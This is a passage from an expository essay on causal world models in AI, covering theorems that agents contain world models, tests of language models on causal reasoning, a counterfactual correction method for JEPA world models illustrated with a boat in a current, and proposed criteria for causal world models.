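A later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* (cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, 2026), addresses the second assumption. The first assumption is the hardest to meet. Current models still lose accuracy when familiar objects appear in unusual surroundings, so the theorem does not show that they contain a good causal model of photographs. It may apply better to a narrow skill that a system performs reliably under many conditions.

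A second theorem considers a variety of goals instead of changes in the environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and two colleagues show that if an agent can reach many different goals, each requiring a series of steps, its choices reveal the probability of each outcome after each action.

Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. An experimenter asks an agent to press it 100 times and lets it commit in advance to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. It will switch at about 70, so the experimenter can infer the probability it acts on, and can do so more precisely with longer sequences. An agent that only pursues one-step goals does not need to know this probability, since pressing the button may be the best move whether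 it works 70% or 90% of the time.

This proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less restrictive conditions. The theorem concerns what follows an action, so the model it guarantees can be used to predict the effects of actions. It does not guarantee that the model can also be used to determine which variables produced the outcome, or what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different.

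Both theorems show how to recover the model by testing behaviour, using variables or states the experimenter has already chosen, but neither makes the model readable. The knowledge could be spread across millions of weights in a form that nobody can inspect or edit, and attempts to read algorithms out of networks show that a flexible translation can easily produce structure that isn't in the network. A developer who suspects an error about a bridge or a drug can test for it, but must first think of the right test. With an explicit model, the developer could come across the error while reading.

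The theorems therefore weaken one argument for explicit causal models, that ordinary training can never produce causal knowledge. They don't weaken the argument from readability, and may even strengthen it, because if capable systems must contain causal models, people have more reason to want to see them.

### Causal questions in words

Researchers have also tested language models by asking them about causes. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 identified with 97% accuracy which of two named variables, such as altitude and temperature, caused the other. Algorithms that analysed measurements of the variables were less accurate. However, a model can answer such questions from general knowledge without looking at any data, and since the pairs had been public for years, the answers might also have been in GPT-4's training data.

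Zečević and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language models are "causal parrots" that repeat causal facts from their training text, much as someone can recite that smoking causes cancer without being able to analyse a medical study. Jin and colleagues tested this more directly the same year. They replaced familiar variables with letters, stated which were correlated, and asked what caused what. The models did little better than guessing. Extra training helped, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

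These results are dated, since all the models are several generations old, but the distinction behind them is still useful. A system that has learned from text that altitude affects temperature has a very good prior, which may be more useful than any discovery algorithm when the dataset is small. For instance, a language model could often supply the causal order, which made such a difference in the exercise and weight example. But it would be least reliable where nobody has yet written down the right answer.

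The ARC-AGI-3 games are relevant to this argument because their rules are new. A model can't have learned from text what an unfamiliar control does, so Astra's results are hard to explain as repetition of causal facts. They show that Astra can learn by experimenting. The games don't test the separate skill of inferring causes from passively recorded data when some influences are hidden.

### What would have happened to the boat?

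Even the most capable learner cannot answer every causal question by using more data. In *Counterfactual World Models*, a preprint from 18 November 2026, Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and Yann LeCun prove this for counterfactuals about individual events. They focus on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), world models that predict a compressed description of the next image instead of its pixels.

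Their main example is a boat that chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. Before it sets off, the best possible model can only predict where it will end up on average. After the boat arrives somewhere unexpected, its operator may ask where another heading would have taken it in the same current. The answer would help distinguish a bad decision from bad luck.

The boat can take only one heading in each current, so the data never contain both outcomes for the same event. Suppose drift varies evenly between 0 and 1 metre on each heading. In one world, a current that causes a drift of 0.9 metres on the first heading would also cause 0.9 on the second. In another, it would cause 0.1 on the second. We couldn't tell these worlds apart from a million trips on each heading, even if someone chose the headings at random. The counterfactual about the heart-failure patient had the same ambiguity.

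A model that generates realistic futures has the same problem. It might infer the random number behind the observed trip and reuse it for the other heading, but the data don't determine whether that number represents the same current under both headings.

Balestriero and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption about physics. If z is the observed outcome of action a, and μ gives the model's average prediction, their estimate for another action a′ is

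z + μ(a′) − μ(a).

Suppose the model predicts that a boat will end up 10 metres downstream if it steers left and 7 if it steers right. The boat steers left and ends up at 12. The current pushed it 2 metres further than expected, so the estimate for steering right is 7 + 2 = 9 metres. The method uses only two predictions from an existing model and one observed outcome, so it needs no new training.

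This is exact if the action and the disturbance add together. Otherwise, it works best over short times. Over a time step h, the effects of steering and of the current each grow in proportion to h, but the effect of one on the other grows in proportion to h², because the boat has to move before it can reach a different part of the current. Halving a short time step therefore cuts the unexplained part of the disturbance's effect to about a quarter. The researchers also prove that no method with the same information can guarantee a substantially smaller error for every system of this kind.

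They tested the correction on simulated robots and vehicles, using existing image encoders and world models trained only on what actually happened. On four simulators, the models explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without the correction and 86–96% with it. These figures rely on an extra step that uses labelled images to convert image features into physical quantities such as joint angles. Without labels, the corrected models explained 73–94%. On a fifth simulator, an underwater vehicle, the method reached 90–94% but needed sixteen times as much data, so the underlying world model can still take a lot of data to train.

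After an event, the researchers also used the estimates to choose an action that would have reached the goal. This succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much can be learned about the disturbance from the outcome. With two further attempts at the same event, success rose to 51–97%, according to Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots*.

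The correction can make predictions worse when its assumption is wrong. Suppose a worn motor delivers 80% of each command on average, but only 60% today. A command of +10 should produce 8 but produces 6. For a command of −10, the correction applies the same difference and predicts −8 − 2 = −10, but the true answer is −6. The uncorrected prediction, −8, is closer. When the researchers simulated faults that scale the command, the correction's squared error was about twice that of an ideal average prediction, which matches their theory. Collisions are also a problem, because a small change in action can determine whether a robot touches an object at all.

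Ordinary data can reveal some of these failures but can never confirm that the assumption holds, so an engineer has to know whether the fault adds a force or weakens the motor. *Look Back* (2026), which also proposes counterfactual world models, proves that its training method recovers true counterfactuals "under mild assumptions". The two results are compatible only if those assumptions, or the data, determine which outcome under one action corresponds to which outcome under another.

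This is a sound objection to the idea that more observations are always enough, but a weaker one to large models in general. The average effects of actions can still be learned under suitable conditions, and most plans require only those. A system trained on physics textbooks also has information that a record of boat trips lacks, and that information may include when forces add. People face the same limit and rely on similar background knowledge.

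The method also needs much less explicit structure than the original proposal. It has no graph, no named causes and no estimate of the current. Adding one causal assumption to an otherwise uninterpretable network is enough to answer the question about the boat.

### A stricter standard

Some researchers would not call such a system a causal world model. According to ACCESS Newswire's *Beyond Correlation* (2026), Biwei Huang of the University of California, San Diego, proposed at a computer vision conference in June 2026 that a causal world model should meet three criteria. It should recover interpretable factors from raw observations, learn how those factors influence one another, and capture how the system changes under different actions. She argued that current language, video and JEPA models all fall short, citing a robot that fails at a familiar task after someone changes the table's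 height by a centimetre.

Huang also founded Aether AI, a company that builds causal world models, and the account of her talk is a press release from that company. In the release, the company claims significant gains on robot tasks with substantially less training data, but gives no figures and names no tasks that others could use to check the claim.

Her criteria are useful because they separate abilities that people often conflate when they argue about large models. In small worlds with clear objects and fixed rules, Astra's success in the games is evidence for the third, and its notes are partial evidence for the first two. The theorems of Richens and colleagues concern the second and third but don't address whether a person could interpret the factors. The corrected boat model answers a question about a single past event, which goes beyond all three criteria, but it doesn't meet the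 first or second. The third may be enough for a company that only wants a robot to cope with a higher table, but an engineer who has to find out why the robot failed, and change only that part, needs all three.
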